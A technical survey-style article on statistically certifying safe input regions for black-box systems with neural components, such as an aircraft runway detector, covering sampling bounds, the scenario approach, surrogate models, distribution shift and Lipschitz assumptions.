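# Approximating safe input regions for black-box systems with neural components

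## Safe input regions and black-box systems

A safe input region is a set of inputs on which a system behaves acceptably. For a crane, engineers can work this region out from the design and present it as a load chart, which lists how much the crane can lift at each reach. A system with a neural network has no such chart, because the network's behavior is determined by training rather than a written design. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call the boundary between where learned perception works and where it fails "poorly characterized". Engineers can still run the system and record which runs went well. Approximating the safe region means using a finite number of those runs to make a claim about all the untested inputs.

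*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) studies a runway detector for landing aircraft. A convolutional neural network takes images from a front-facing camera, marks the corners of the runway and draws a box around it. A run fails if the network misses the runway. For each run, the researchers chose the glide angle (how steeply the aircraft descends, from 1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and a flight simulator generated the matching image.

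### The safe set, purity and coverage

Write $X$ for the set of all inputs under consideration, which for the detector is a rectangle of angles and distances. Treat the system under test as a function $f$ that takes each input $x$ to an outcome $f(x)$. The specification is the written condition that decides whether a run counts as safe, and $\psi$ stands for the outcomes that meet it; for the detector, those in which the network finds the runway. The safe set is then

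$$S = \{x \in X : f(x) \in \psi\}.$$

Researchers who verify neural networks call this set a preimage, meaning all the inputs that a function maps to a given set of outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model scope" for much the same idea, the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate or safe.

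Nobody knows $S$ in advance. A method returns some other set, the learned region $L$, and two ratios describe how well it matches:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\mu(L \cap S)}{\mu(L)}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\mu(L \cap S)}{\mu(S)}.$$

Purity is the share of the learned region that is safe. Coverage is the share of the safe set that the learned region contains. The symbol $\mu$ denotes size, which can mean either volume or probability.

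Coverage by volume can differ greatly from coverage by probability. In Moss and colleagues' input distribution for real approaches, the glide angle follows a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and short distances are more likely than long ones. Angles from 4 to 7 degrees fill half the rectangle, but only about 2 percent of approaches in this distribution are that steep. If the detector worked everywhere, a learned region that stopped at 4 degrees would have a coverage of 50 percent by volume and 98 percent by probability. Volume is a reasonable default when nobody has a good model of how the system will be used. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) does this by using a uniform distribution, which gives every state equal weight.

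Most users want an under-approximation, a learned region meant to lie wholly inside the safe set. An over-approximation contains the whole safe set and some unsafe inputs. Users prefer an under-approximation because including an unsafe input is the more dangerous mistake. It leads someone to trust the detector when it will miss the runway, whereas leaving out a safe input makes a crew abandon a landing or an engineer run a test unnecessarily. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, give a further reason. The volume of an under-approximation is a lower bound on the volume of the safe set, so it can support a claim such as "at least 80 percent of these inputs are safe". An over-approximation cannot support such a claim, because its volume includes unsafe inputs. They therefore look for the largest under-approximation they can find.

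A learned region must be large as well as pure, since even an empty region contains no unsafe inputs. Suppose the safe set fills half the detector's rectangle. A learned region 0.2 degrees wide and 1.2 nautical miles long, 99 percent of it safe, then has a coverage of 2 percent. A runtime monitor (a component that checks during operation whether the present input lies in the learned region) would reject the detector for most of every approach, because the region spans only 1.2 of the nearly 4 miles the aircraft has to fly. Miao and colleagues face the same problem with cars. A cruise control that always brakes and stops is trivially safe, so they also require any safety correction to interfere as little as possible.

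Purity is also easy to overestimate from a few samples. If a fifth of a box is unsafe, five random runs inside it will still all come out safe about one time in three. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) warns about regions that look pure only because few samples fell in them, and it aims for a weaker guarantee than strict under-approximation. The region must have coverage of at least $c$ and an unsafe share (one minus the purity) of at most $\varepsilon$, and both must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of samples. This probability is called the confidence, and the guarantee is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

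### Four tasks

Much testing of black-box systems is meant to find failures or estimate their probability, rather than to approximate a safe region. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) organises the field around falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. In its notation, $x$ is a sequence of disturbances over time, but for a single image it can be only the angle and the distance.

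Falsification is the search for any input that breaks the specification:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

One angle and distance at which the network misses the runway is enough, and the search can stop there. Most-likely failure analysis needs a probability density $p(x)$ over inputs as well, and looks for the failure that is likeliest in use:

$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

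A miss at 3 degrees and half a mile out would count for far more here than a miss at 6.5 degrees, where aircraft hardly ever fly. Failure probability estimation returns a single number, the chance that an input drawn from $p$ falls outside the safe set:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

Mapping the region means recovering $S$ itself, or equivalently its boundary. Suppose one detector misses every runway at glide angles above 4 degrees, and another misses every runway at angles below 2. Because the bell curve is symmetric around 3 degrees, both have a failure probability of about 2 percent, and a buyer who knew only that figure could not tell them apart. Maps of their safe sets would show that the first is unfit for steep approaches and the second for shallow ones. The safe set also stays the same if an operator starts to fly steeper approaches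 to the same runway, whereas the failure probability has to be estimated again because $p$ changes. Moss and colleagues stress how strongly that probability depends on the assumed distribution.

Marzari and colleagues point out that a map, unlike isolated counterexamples, shows where the unsafe inputs lie and how many there are. Developers can then focus debugging and new training data on those regions, and the system can avoid them in operation. Mapping requires more runs than falsification, which stops at the first failure, because it needs runs on both sides of the entire boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

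*Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and failure probability as sampling problems, then turns to formal methods for questions such as which states a system can reach. Mapping a safe region from runs doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it uses a sample to estimate a set. The term "coverage" can also mislead. Corso and colleagues use it for how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible tests, so coverage can be high even when hardly any of that space is safe.

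### What the tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines degrees of access to a system. With black-box access, a tester designs inputs, runs the system and observes the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the network's weights, internal signals and gradients (how the output responds to small changes), and can train the network further. Grey-box access allows a limited part of this. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material about how the developers built the system, such as documentation and training data. For the runway detector, that could include a list of the airports and weather in the training images, which a tester could use to decide where to look first.

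Some systems have to be treated as black boxes because their suppliers keep the weights secret. Corso and colleagues also apply the term to systems whose models are too complex to reason about, including networks with millions or billions of weights, even when those weights are open. Zhang and colleagues use a white-box method, which requires the weights. They compute bounds backwards through the network's layers, from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce it.

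Casper and colleagues write mainly about audits of general AI systems, but two of their objections to black-box testing also apply to safe input regions. The tester cannot examine the parts of the system separately, and can easily miss anomalous failures that ordinary test inputs do not trigger. The second objection is more serious for a learned region, because the region may contain a small unsafe pocket that the outputs for nearby inputs do not reveal.

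### Pixels or scenario parameters

The network's input is an image, so a tester could in principle define the region in pixel space. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, explain the difficulty using a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each input is a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, while the aircraft's state is described by two numbers, its sideways position and its heading error. Dividing every axis into ten steps gives 100 cells in the state space and $10^{128}$ in the image space.

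Even with unlimited computing power, $X$ would still have to be defined, which means specifying every pixel pattern that looks like a runway. Adding bounded noise to known images avoids this problem, but Katz and colleagues note that it leaves out differences such as lighting and skid marks. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) likewise finds no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system may encounter in the real world.

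Scenario parameters avoid this problem. They are a few numbers, such as angle, distance or weather, from which a simulator builds the full input. Unlike a region of pixel space, a region over these parameters is readable, so a pilot can check whether the aircraft's angle is between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees and its distance is within 3 miles. Safety conditions also usually concern positions and distances. The parameters tend to follow the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work, though Dario and colleagues caution that limits on those conditions do not always match limits on images.

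The trouble is that many images share one angle and distance. Miao and colleagues model perception as a function of the state $x$ and an environment $e$, which holds factors like light, fog and rain. A point in the detector's rectangle fixes $x$ and leaves $e$ open. With the outcome now written as $f(x,e)$, the statement "3 degrees at 2 miles is safe" could mean any of these:

- $f(x,e_0) \in \psi$: the run is safe in the one environment $e_0$ that the simulator used.
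- $f(x,e) \in \psi$ for every $e$ in a stated set $E$.
- $\Pr_e[f(x,e) \in \psi] \ge 1-\alpha$: when the environment varies at random, the chance of failure is at most $\alpha$.

These are very different claims, but a drawing of the region looks the same for all of them. A region learned in clear conditions at noon supports no conclusion about dusk. Moss and colleagues name roll angle, time of day, weather and runways at other airports as parameters that a larger study could include. Each added parameter closes a gap in what the region covers but also enlarges the space to be sampled.

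Often only the probabilistic reading is realistic. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) observe that simulators have some randomness (pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA move at random, for example) and that two nearly identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. They therefore reject the idea of a 100 percent safe region and place the boundary where the probability of a violation crosses a set threshold.

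Katz and colleagues try to account for the missing images by training a second network, a generator, to produce runway images from the two state variables and two random inputs that represent the remaining variation. A guarantee for the combined network covers every image the generator can produce, but no others.

### A network alone and the system around it

*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes vision-based landing pipelines that run from runway detection through estimates of the aircraft's position and orientation to guidance. The specification that matters for passenger safety covers the whole pipeline throughout the approach, while the detector's specification covers only a single image.

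Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, separate the two cases for self-driving cars. In offline testing the network runs alone on prepared images, and the tester measures prediction error, for instance the average gap between the steering angle it outputs and the correct one. In online testing the network sits inside the car. Its output moves the car, the movement changes the next image, and the tester watches for violations of a safety requirement. Following Miao and colleagues, one can write this loop as

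$$x_{t+1} = d\big(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e))\big),$$

where $h$ is the perception network, $g$ the controller that acts on its estimate, and $d$ the physics of the vehicle. The input to the full system is now a starting state and an environment, and the outcome is the entire sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ Both $f$ and the specification have changed, so the safe set has changed with them.

Neither safe set necessarily contains the other. Errors too small to count in a single image can build up over many images until the vehicle leaves the road. Conversely, a clear mistake can be harmless. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops, as it should. They add that reliable components can still interact in ways that cause an accident. A safe region learned for the runway detector therefore doesn't apply to the landing system unless someone also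 works out how detection errors propagate through the rest of the system.

Evidence about an estimated safe region can come from proofs, experiments on known functions, simulation, or operation. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but is only as reliable as those assumptions. If researchers test a method on a function whose safe set they already know, they can compute purity and coverage exactly, though this tests the method and not any particular aircraft. A simulation study runs the real network in a simulated environment. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the points that are safe to fly and comparing the outcomes with the simulated ones. In operation, the environment is real, but testers no longer choose the inputs, and a rare failure may take years to appear.

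## What random samples can guarantee

A tester who chooses inputs at random can prove something about the untested inputs without knowing how the system works inside. The simplest such result concerns one box in the input space. For the runway detector, the box could be glide angles from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees and distances from 1 to 3 nautical miles.

### One box

Let $p$ be the purity of the box. The tester draws $n$ inputs independently and uniformly from the box and runs the system on each. Every run is safe with probability $p$, so all $n$ are safe with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is lower than some target $R$, this probability is lower than $R^n$. The tester therefore picks $n$ so that $R^n \le \delta$, which means

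$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

A box that falls short of the target now passes with probability less than $\delta$. For $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the formula gives 1,379 runs. If all of them are safe, the tester can state with 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of the box is safe.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, take the formula from a 1942 theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks about measured quantities. Suppose each run yields a number, such as the distance in pixels between the runway corners that the network marks and the true ones, and the tester notes the largest of $n$ such errors. The share of all future errors that stay below this maximum depends on the sample, so it is itself random, with density $n x^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1. The chance that it is at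 least $R$ is

$$n\int_R^1 x^{n-1}\,dx = 1 - R^n.$$

This holds for any continuous distribution of errors, so the tester needs no model of the network.

The 99.9 percent describes the test and not the box. Out of 1,000 boxes with a purity just under 99.5 percent, about one would pass. The test is also harsh on good boxes. One that is 99.9 percent safe, comfortably above the target, still produces at least one failure in 1,379 runs about three times in four. A tester can allow for this by deciding beforehand to tolerate up to $r$ failures, with $n$ large enough that

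$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i} \le \delta.$$

With $r = 5$, about 3,300 runs give the same guarantee, and the 99.9 percent box passes almost nine times in ten. The tester has to fix $r$ and $n$ in advance, because sampling until the results look good enough gives a much weaker guarantee.

Raising the required purity $R$ adds far more runs than raising the confidence. When $R$ is close to 1, the formula is roughly $n \approx \ln(1/\delta)/(1-R)$, so halving the permitted unsafe share doubles the number of runs, as does going from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent confidence. Certifying with 99.9 percent confidence that at most one input in a million is unsafe takes 6.9 million runs. A better analysis of the same samples would not help much. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), which studies systems that feed a model's predictions into an optimizer,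 notes that even detecting a violation rate $\nu$ with some fixed probability takes on the order of $1/\nu$ random samples.

The formula also works when the environment varies, provided each run draws a new environment at random. Then $p$ is the chance that a random angle and distance are safe in random weather. Because $p$ is an average over the box, a large area where the detector never fails can keep $p$ high even if the detector fails in half of all weather in one corner.

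### Many boxes

A learned region usually consists of many boxes, and each one is another chance for a bad box to slip through. A tester who tried 10,000 boxes, all just under the target, with 1,379 runs each would expect about ten to pass. To have 99.9 percent confidence in all of them at once, the tester needs

$$(1-R^n)^k \ge 1-\delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\delta)^{1/k}\big)}{\ln R},$$

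where $k$ is the number of boxes. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ in the original formula gives almost the same answer. For $k = 10{,}000$ it is 3,216 runs per box, a little over twice as many as for a single box. In their method ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues round this up to 3,500.

The total is still 32 million runs. A small network running alone completes them quickly, but a flight simulator that took a minute per run would need 61 years.

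The theorem behind ε-ProVe allows $k$ to be the number of boxes returned, but every box tested could have passed by luck. Suppose a search tests a million boxes, nearly all just under the target, and returns a thousand. If the tester corrects for only a thousand, each bad box has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, so about one is expected to pass. The confidence in the whole region is then about 37 percent instead of 99.9. Correcting for all million boxes avoids this problem and requires about 1,380 more runs per box.

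### The scenario approach

Testing boxes one at a time leaves open how to find them. The scenario approach uses a single set of samples both to shape a region and to certify it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, who apply it to invariant sets (sets of states that a system does not leave once it is inside), credit it to a 2006 paper by the control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi. The approach deals with optimization problems that have infinitely many constraints:

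$$\min_{\gamma}\; J(\gamma) \quad\text{such that}\quad g(\gamma, x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in X.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of $m$ unknown numbers, $J$ is the quantity to minimize, and each input $x$ contributes one constraint. Checking every input is impossible, so the tester draws $K$ inputs at random and solves the problem with only those $K$ constraints. The solution satisfies all of them by construction, but it may break others that the tester never sampled. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, give the standard limit on how many. If the problem is convex in $\gamma$ and has a solution, and

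$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2}{K}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m\right),$$

then with confidence at least $1-\beta$ the inputs whose constraints the solution breaks have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\beta$ has the same role here as $\delta$ had for boxes. Like Wilks's theorem, the result holds for any input distribution.

The two results coincide when there is only one unknown. For example, a fixed formula might predict the detector's error at each angle and distance, with the unknown being the smallest margin $\xi$ such that no prediction is off by more than $\xi$. The value of $\xi$ computed from $K$ samples is the largest discrepancy among them, which is the maximum in Wilks's theorem.

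More unknowns require more samples because they let the solution adapt to the particular inputs drawn. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) bases its version of the result on the fact that, in a convex problem with $m$ unknowns, at most $m$ of the sampled constraints determine the optimum. A tester could delete all the others and get the same answer. Now pick any $m$ samples and solve the problem with those alone. The other $K-m$ samples had no influence on that solution, so if it breaks more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all constraints, the chance that none of them exposes it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{K-m}$. Adding this up over every possible choice of $m$ samples gives

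$$\binom{K}{m}(1-\varepsilon)^{K-m}$$

as a limit on the probability of a bad solution. A sharper version, which Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, use, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{K}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{K-i} \le \beta.$$

This is the condition for a box test that tolerates $m-1$ failures, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $1-R$. Each additional unknown therefore requires as many extra samples as tolerating one more failure.

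### From samples to a learned region

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Safe inputs approximation for black-box systems*, turned the scenario approach into a way of mapping safe inputs. Their method fits a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the outcome of runs not made, and then uses the surrogate with a safety margin to decide which inputs to keep. To follow it with the runway detector, let $f(x)$ be the error in pixels at input $x$, and suppose that a run is safe if the error is at most 10. The steps are these:

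1. Draw $K$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$ independently from the input distribution, run the system on each, and record the outputs $y_i = f(x_i)$.
2. Choose a template for the surrogate, such as a polynomial of degree 4 in the angle and the distance. Its coefficients $c$ are unknown. The template $w(c, x)$ may curve in $x$ but must be linear in $c$.
3. Find the coefficients that make the largest discrepancy at the sampled inputs as small as possible. That largest discrepancy is the margin $\xi$.
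4. Keep the inputs at which the prediction plus the margin still meets the specification.

The third step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably. Xue and colleagues write it out in their 2020 paper for systems that evolve over time. Without the time variable it is

$$\min_{c,\,\xi}\; \xi \quad\text{such that}\quad -\xi \le w(c, x_i) - y_i \le \xi \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, K,$$

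with fixed upper limits on the size of $c$ and $\xi$. If $c^*$ and $\xi^*$ are the solution, the learned region is

$$L = \{x \in X : w(c^*, x) + \xi^* \le 10\}.$$

With a margin of 3 pixels, an input with a predicted error of 6 is included in the region because the prediction plus the margin is 9, which is within the limit. An input with a predicted error of 8 is excluded, even though its true error may well be 8 and therefore acceptable, because the guarantee requires allowing for the full margin.

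The scenario bound guarantees, with confidence $1-\beta$, that the true error differs from the prediction by more than $\xi^*$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the input distribution. An unsafe input has a true error above 10, but $L$ contains only inputs whose prediction plus the margin is at most 10. Any unsafe input in $L$ must therefore be one of these exceptions, so the unsafe part of $L$ has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Xue and colleagues call $L$ a PAC under-approximation.

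The detector's error doesn't have to be a polynomial for the argument to hold. A template that fits the error poorly produces a large margin, which shrinks the region, perhaps to nothing, but the limit on the region's unsafe part still holds.

The number of samples needed depends on how many unknowns the template has. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 coefficients with two inputs and 1,001 with ten, and the margin adds one more unknown. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, the two versions of the bound require the following numbers of samples:

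| Template | Unknowns $m$ | Samples, simple formula | Samples, sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 1 | 4,806 | 2,292 |
| Degree 4, two inputs | 16 | 7,806 | about 5,550 |
| Linear plus constant, 128 inputs | 130 | 30,606 | about 21,600 |
| Degree 4, ten inputs | 1,002 | 205,006 | about 122,000 |

The row with 128 inputs corresponds to the small taxiway images of 8 by 16 pixels. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of template, an affine function (linear plus constant), to approximate a neural network's behavior near a given input with a PAC guarantee. A polynomial of degree 4 in 128 inputs would have 12 million coefficients and need over 2 billion samples.

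Xue and colleagues point out that the size of their linear program doesn't depend on the dimension of the system's state space. That is an advantage for a landing system with hundreds of internal variables and two scenario parameters. It doesn't help when there are many inputs, because then the template has to grow or it will be too crude to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.

Heinlein and colleagues also show that the average error is at most $m/(K+1)$. For the polynomial in two inputs, this bound is 0.2 percent, a fifth of the guaranteed 1 percent. The guaranteed figure is larger because it holds with such high confidence that a sample unlucky enough to violate it is practically impossible.

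### The same machinery over time

The 2020 paper applies the method to systems that change continuously. In one example, Xue and colleagues simulate a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, for 10 time units from a single starting point, and count values of 3 or more as unsafe. Fitting a degree-6 polynomial in time to 10,811 randomly sampled moments gives a margin of 0.33. The fitted curve plus this margin stays below 3 throughout, so with confidence $1-10^{-20}$ the oscillator spends at most 0.1 time units in the unsafe range. When the researchers checked a million evenly spaced moments, the true curve stayed within the margin of the fitted one at all of them.

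A guarantee for a whole set of starting points is weaker because it needs one error limit for the moments in time and another for the starting points. For the oscillator, Xue and colleagues used 207 moments and 125 starting points to conclude that more than half of the starting points lead to at most 3 unsafe time units out of 10. This guarantee was valid but far too pessimistic, since none of the 10,000 new trajectories they then simulated came close to 3 unsafe time units.

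The linear program also becomes large, because every combination of a moment and a starting point adds constraints. For a predator-prey model with 36 unknowns, the formula required 1,181 moments at each of 1,181 starting points, and the researchers had no solution after two hours. They then fitted the coefficients on 50 moments and 50 starting points, froze them, and solved for the margin alone, which needs only 481 of each. This took under five minutes and gave a margin of 1.49. Solving in two steps is sound as long as the second sample is independent of the first, since the frozen surrogate is then a fixed formula with one unknown margin.

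The margin depends heavily on how good the surrogate is. In the predator-prey model, it rose to about 25 when the template ignored the starting point and predicted the same curve for all of them. In a system with 101 state variables, a similar template gave a margin of 0.36 at degree 2 and 0.12 at degree 4. This example shows that the method can check whether a whole input set is safe in a high-dimensional system, but it doesn't show that the method can map the safe part of such a set. A template that ignores the input predicts the same outcome everywhere, so it can only accept all the inputs or reject them all.

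All of these results assume exact measurements. Xue and colleagues leave noisy sensors and inputs to future work. This limitation matters more for physical trials than for simulation.

### A share of the domain is not a share of the region

The scenario bound limits the unsafe inputs in $L$ as a share of the whole input distribution. A user of the region cares about its purity, and the bound only implies

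$$\text{purity} \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{P(L)},$$

where $P(L)$ is the probability that a random input falls in the region. If $L$ fills 5 percent of the domain and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, as much as 20 percent of the region may be unsafe. A region that fills less than 1 percent could be unsafe throughout.

The direct remedy is a smaller $\varepsilon$. To guarantee 99 percent purity in a region that fills 5 percent of the domain, the tester needs $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, and the sample for the polynomial in two inputs grows from 7,806 to about 156,000. Sampling inside the region takes far fewer runs. The tester fits a surrogate with however many runs seem sensible, fixes $L$, and then draws new inputs only from $L$. Finding these inputs takes very little computation, because the surrogate alone determines whether a candidate lies in the region. About one candidate in twenty does, and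 the tester runs the real system only on those. Wilks's formula then applies to $L$ as it did to a box, and 2,292 safe runs are enough for 99 percent purity at the same confidence of $1-10^{-10}$.

The surrogate therefore no longer has to provide any guarantee, so the tester can use a neural network or any other model to which no scenario bound applies. If the region fails, the tester has to shrink it and test again on a new sample, dividing $\delta$ among the attempts.

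### Samples that chose the region cannot certify it

The new sample is essential because the runs used to choose a region can overstate its purity. Suppose a tester divides a domain into 10,000 small boxes, each 80 percent safe, and runs 20 random inputs in each. In about 115 boxes, all 20 runs will be safe by luck. If the tester keeps those boxes as the learned region, it will contain about 2,300 runs and no failures. Applying Wilks's formula to those runs would give a certified purity of 99.5 percent, although the region is only 80 percent safe.

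The error from reusing samples is smaller in practice but easy to measure. Marzari and colleagues tested their 2025 method RF-ProVe, which proposes boxes with decision trees and then applies the Wilks bound, with and without its step of fresh sampling. Without fresh samples, 3.5 percent of the region was unsafe for a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon, and 3.4 percent for one that brings an aircraft back into formation. With them, the unsafe share was 0.3 percent in both tasks. The step made little difference in a simple pole-balancing task, where the unsafe share was 0.39 percent without it and 0.3 percent with it. The published algorithm still reuses some samples, because it accepts a box without new runs if the box already contains enough safe training samples.

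The scenario approach can use the same sample to fit a region and to certify it because the term $m$ in its sample-size bound accounts for the fitting. This holds only for a template chosen in advance. If a tester tries ten templates and keeps the one with the smallest margin, $m$ doesn't account for that extra choice. If the ten were listed before sampling began, dividing $\beta$ by ten restores the guarantee, which requires 461 more samples when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the tester invented the last template after looking at a plot of the failures, this correction isn't enough, and the region has to be certified with new samples.

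A third option is to draw a sample large enough to justify any choice from a stated class. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems*, does this using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the members of a class can split into two groups in every possible way. For rectangles aligned with the axes of a plane, it is 4. If the VC dimension is finite, there is a sample size at which, with high confidence, every specification learned from the data also holds for new runs. Blohm derives upper limits on this dimension for specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on behavior over time, and finds the sample sizes manageable even for complex classes. This approach suits a tester who has a fixed archive of runs and can't make more. When new runs are available, certifying one finished region usually takes fewer runs than guaranteeing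 every region the data might have suggested.

### A different input distribution

Every guarantee so far refers to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. If operation follows another one, the same unsafe inputs may come up more often. Let $\hat{q}$ be the density used for sampling and $q$ the density in operation, and let

$$M = \sup_x \frac{q(x)}{\hat{q}(x)}$$

be the largest ratio between them. Then any set of inputs is at most $M$ times as likely in operation as in the sample, and a guaranteed error of $\varepsilon$ becomes at most $M\varepsilon$. Heinlein and colleagues use this in reverse. To be sure of $\varepsilon$ in operation, the tester certifies $\varepsilon/M$ on the sampling distribution.

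A tester might sample glide angles uniformly from 1 to 7 degrees and certify that at most 0.5 percent of that range is unsafe. If real approaches follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, angles near 3 degrees occur about 4.8 times as often in real approaches as in the samples, so up to 2.4 percent of real approaches could be unsafe. Lowering that bound to 0.5 percent takes about 6,600 runs instead of 1,379.

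The ratio can also be so large that the bound becomes useless. Suppose the tester had sampled from the bell curve itself and the operator later switched to steeper approaches, centered on 4 degrees. At 7 degrees the new density is 1.2 million times the old one. Heinlein and colleagues give a formula for bell curves that shows how to avoid this. With sampling mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and operating values $\mu$ and $\sigma$,

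$$M = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{2(\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2)}\right),$$

provided that $\hat\sigma$ is larger than $\sigma$. A sampling distribution centered on 3.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of only 2.4 to both the old approaches and the new ones. A tester who expects operations to change should therefore sample more widely than current use would suggest.

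Heinlein and colleagues tested the bound on a controller that plans with 1,000 sampled disturbances. They drew the samples uniformly from a square, but the real disturbances came only from its four corners, so the ratio $M$ was 4. Over 800 repetitions, with 40,000 simulated trajectories each, their predicted distribution of failure rates lay slightly above the measured one and had the same shape. The prediction was close because they had chosen disturbances near the worst case for that ratio. A milder change would have left a wider gap. In another example, with a target error of 1 percent, the tester had to certify an error of 0.49 percent when using $M$. No positive error was low enough when they replaced $M$ with any of three common measures of the distance between distributions, including the total variation distance.

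If the tester knows the new distribution, the old runs may be enough. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) describes how to resample existing data so that they resemble a sample from the target distribution. In the simplest scheme, the tester keeps each old run with a probability proportional to the density ratio at its input. About 1,380 of 6,600 uniform runs survive, which is the number Wilks's formula requires for the new distribution. For cases where the tester knows the size of a change but not its form, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes robust versions of conformal prediction. Conformal prediction sets an error margin from the ranked errors of earlier runs, and the robust versions widen this margin to allow for a limited change. They are too conservative unless the change is small.

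None of these corrections helps with inputs the tester could never have drawn. If every sampled approach took place in daylight, the ratio for night approaches is infinite. The corrections also assume that the system still responds to a given input as before. A new camera or a retrained network changes $f$ itself, so the old runs describe a different system. The learned region can itself change the input distribution. *Performative Scenario Optimization* studies problems of this kind, in which the distribution depends on the decision taken. If an airline permits automatic landings only inside the region, crews will fly to stay within it, perhaps close to its edge, where a surrogate is most likely to be wrong.

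### Where the unsafe inputs lie

Even with fresh samples and an unchanged distribution, the bound limits only the total size of the unsafe part. A test with no failures gives no information about where that part is, and a few failures give little. According to *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, a handful of violating samples is too few to usefully estimate the average position of the violations, let alone their spread.

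For some uses, the location of the failures hardly matters. A detector that takes a single picture at a random point in the box will fail at most once in 200 times on average, wherever the failures are. But a landing aircraft flies through the box from one end to the other. The box covers 2 nautical miles of distance and could contain an unsafe band 0.01 nautical miles deep, about 19 meters, that extends across every glide angle. The band would take up only 0.5 percent of the box, which is within the certificate's limit, yet every approach would pass through it. Whether a failure that lasts a fraction of a second is dangerous depends on the rest of the landing system.

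More samples make the permitted band thinner, but no finite number eliminates it. To rule the band out, the tester would need to know how much the detector's output can change between sampled inputs.

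## What smoothness assumptions add

Suppose a million random runs of the runway detector were all safe. Any combination of glide angle and distance that no run used can be enclosed in a circle small enough to contain no sampled point. A detector that fails everywhere inside that circle and matches the real one elsewhere would have produced the same results, so no one could tell the two detectors apart from those results alone.

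To say that every point of a region is safe, the tester has to assume a limit on how steeply the error can rise. Assuming only that the error changes continuously isn't enough, because it could still rise smoothly from 4 pixels at the edge of the circle to 50 at the center.

### A limit on the slope

Let $f(x)$ again be the detector's error in pixels, with a run counting as safe if the error is at most 10, and rescale the angle and the distance so that each runs from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz assumption says that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input:

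$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad\text{for all } x, x' \in X.$$

If a run at $x$ gives an error of 4 pixels, its safety margin $s$ is 6 pixels. At a distance $r$ from $x$ the error is at most $4 + Lr$, so every input within

$$r = \frac{s}{L}$$

of $x$ is safe. With $L = 30$, one run certifies a ball of radius 0.2. The certificate covers every point of the ball. If measurements can be off by up to $E$, the tester subtracts $E$ from the margin first.

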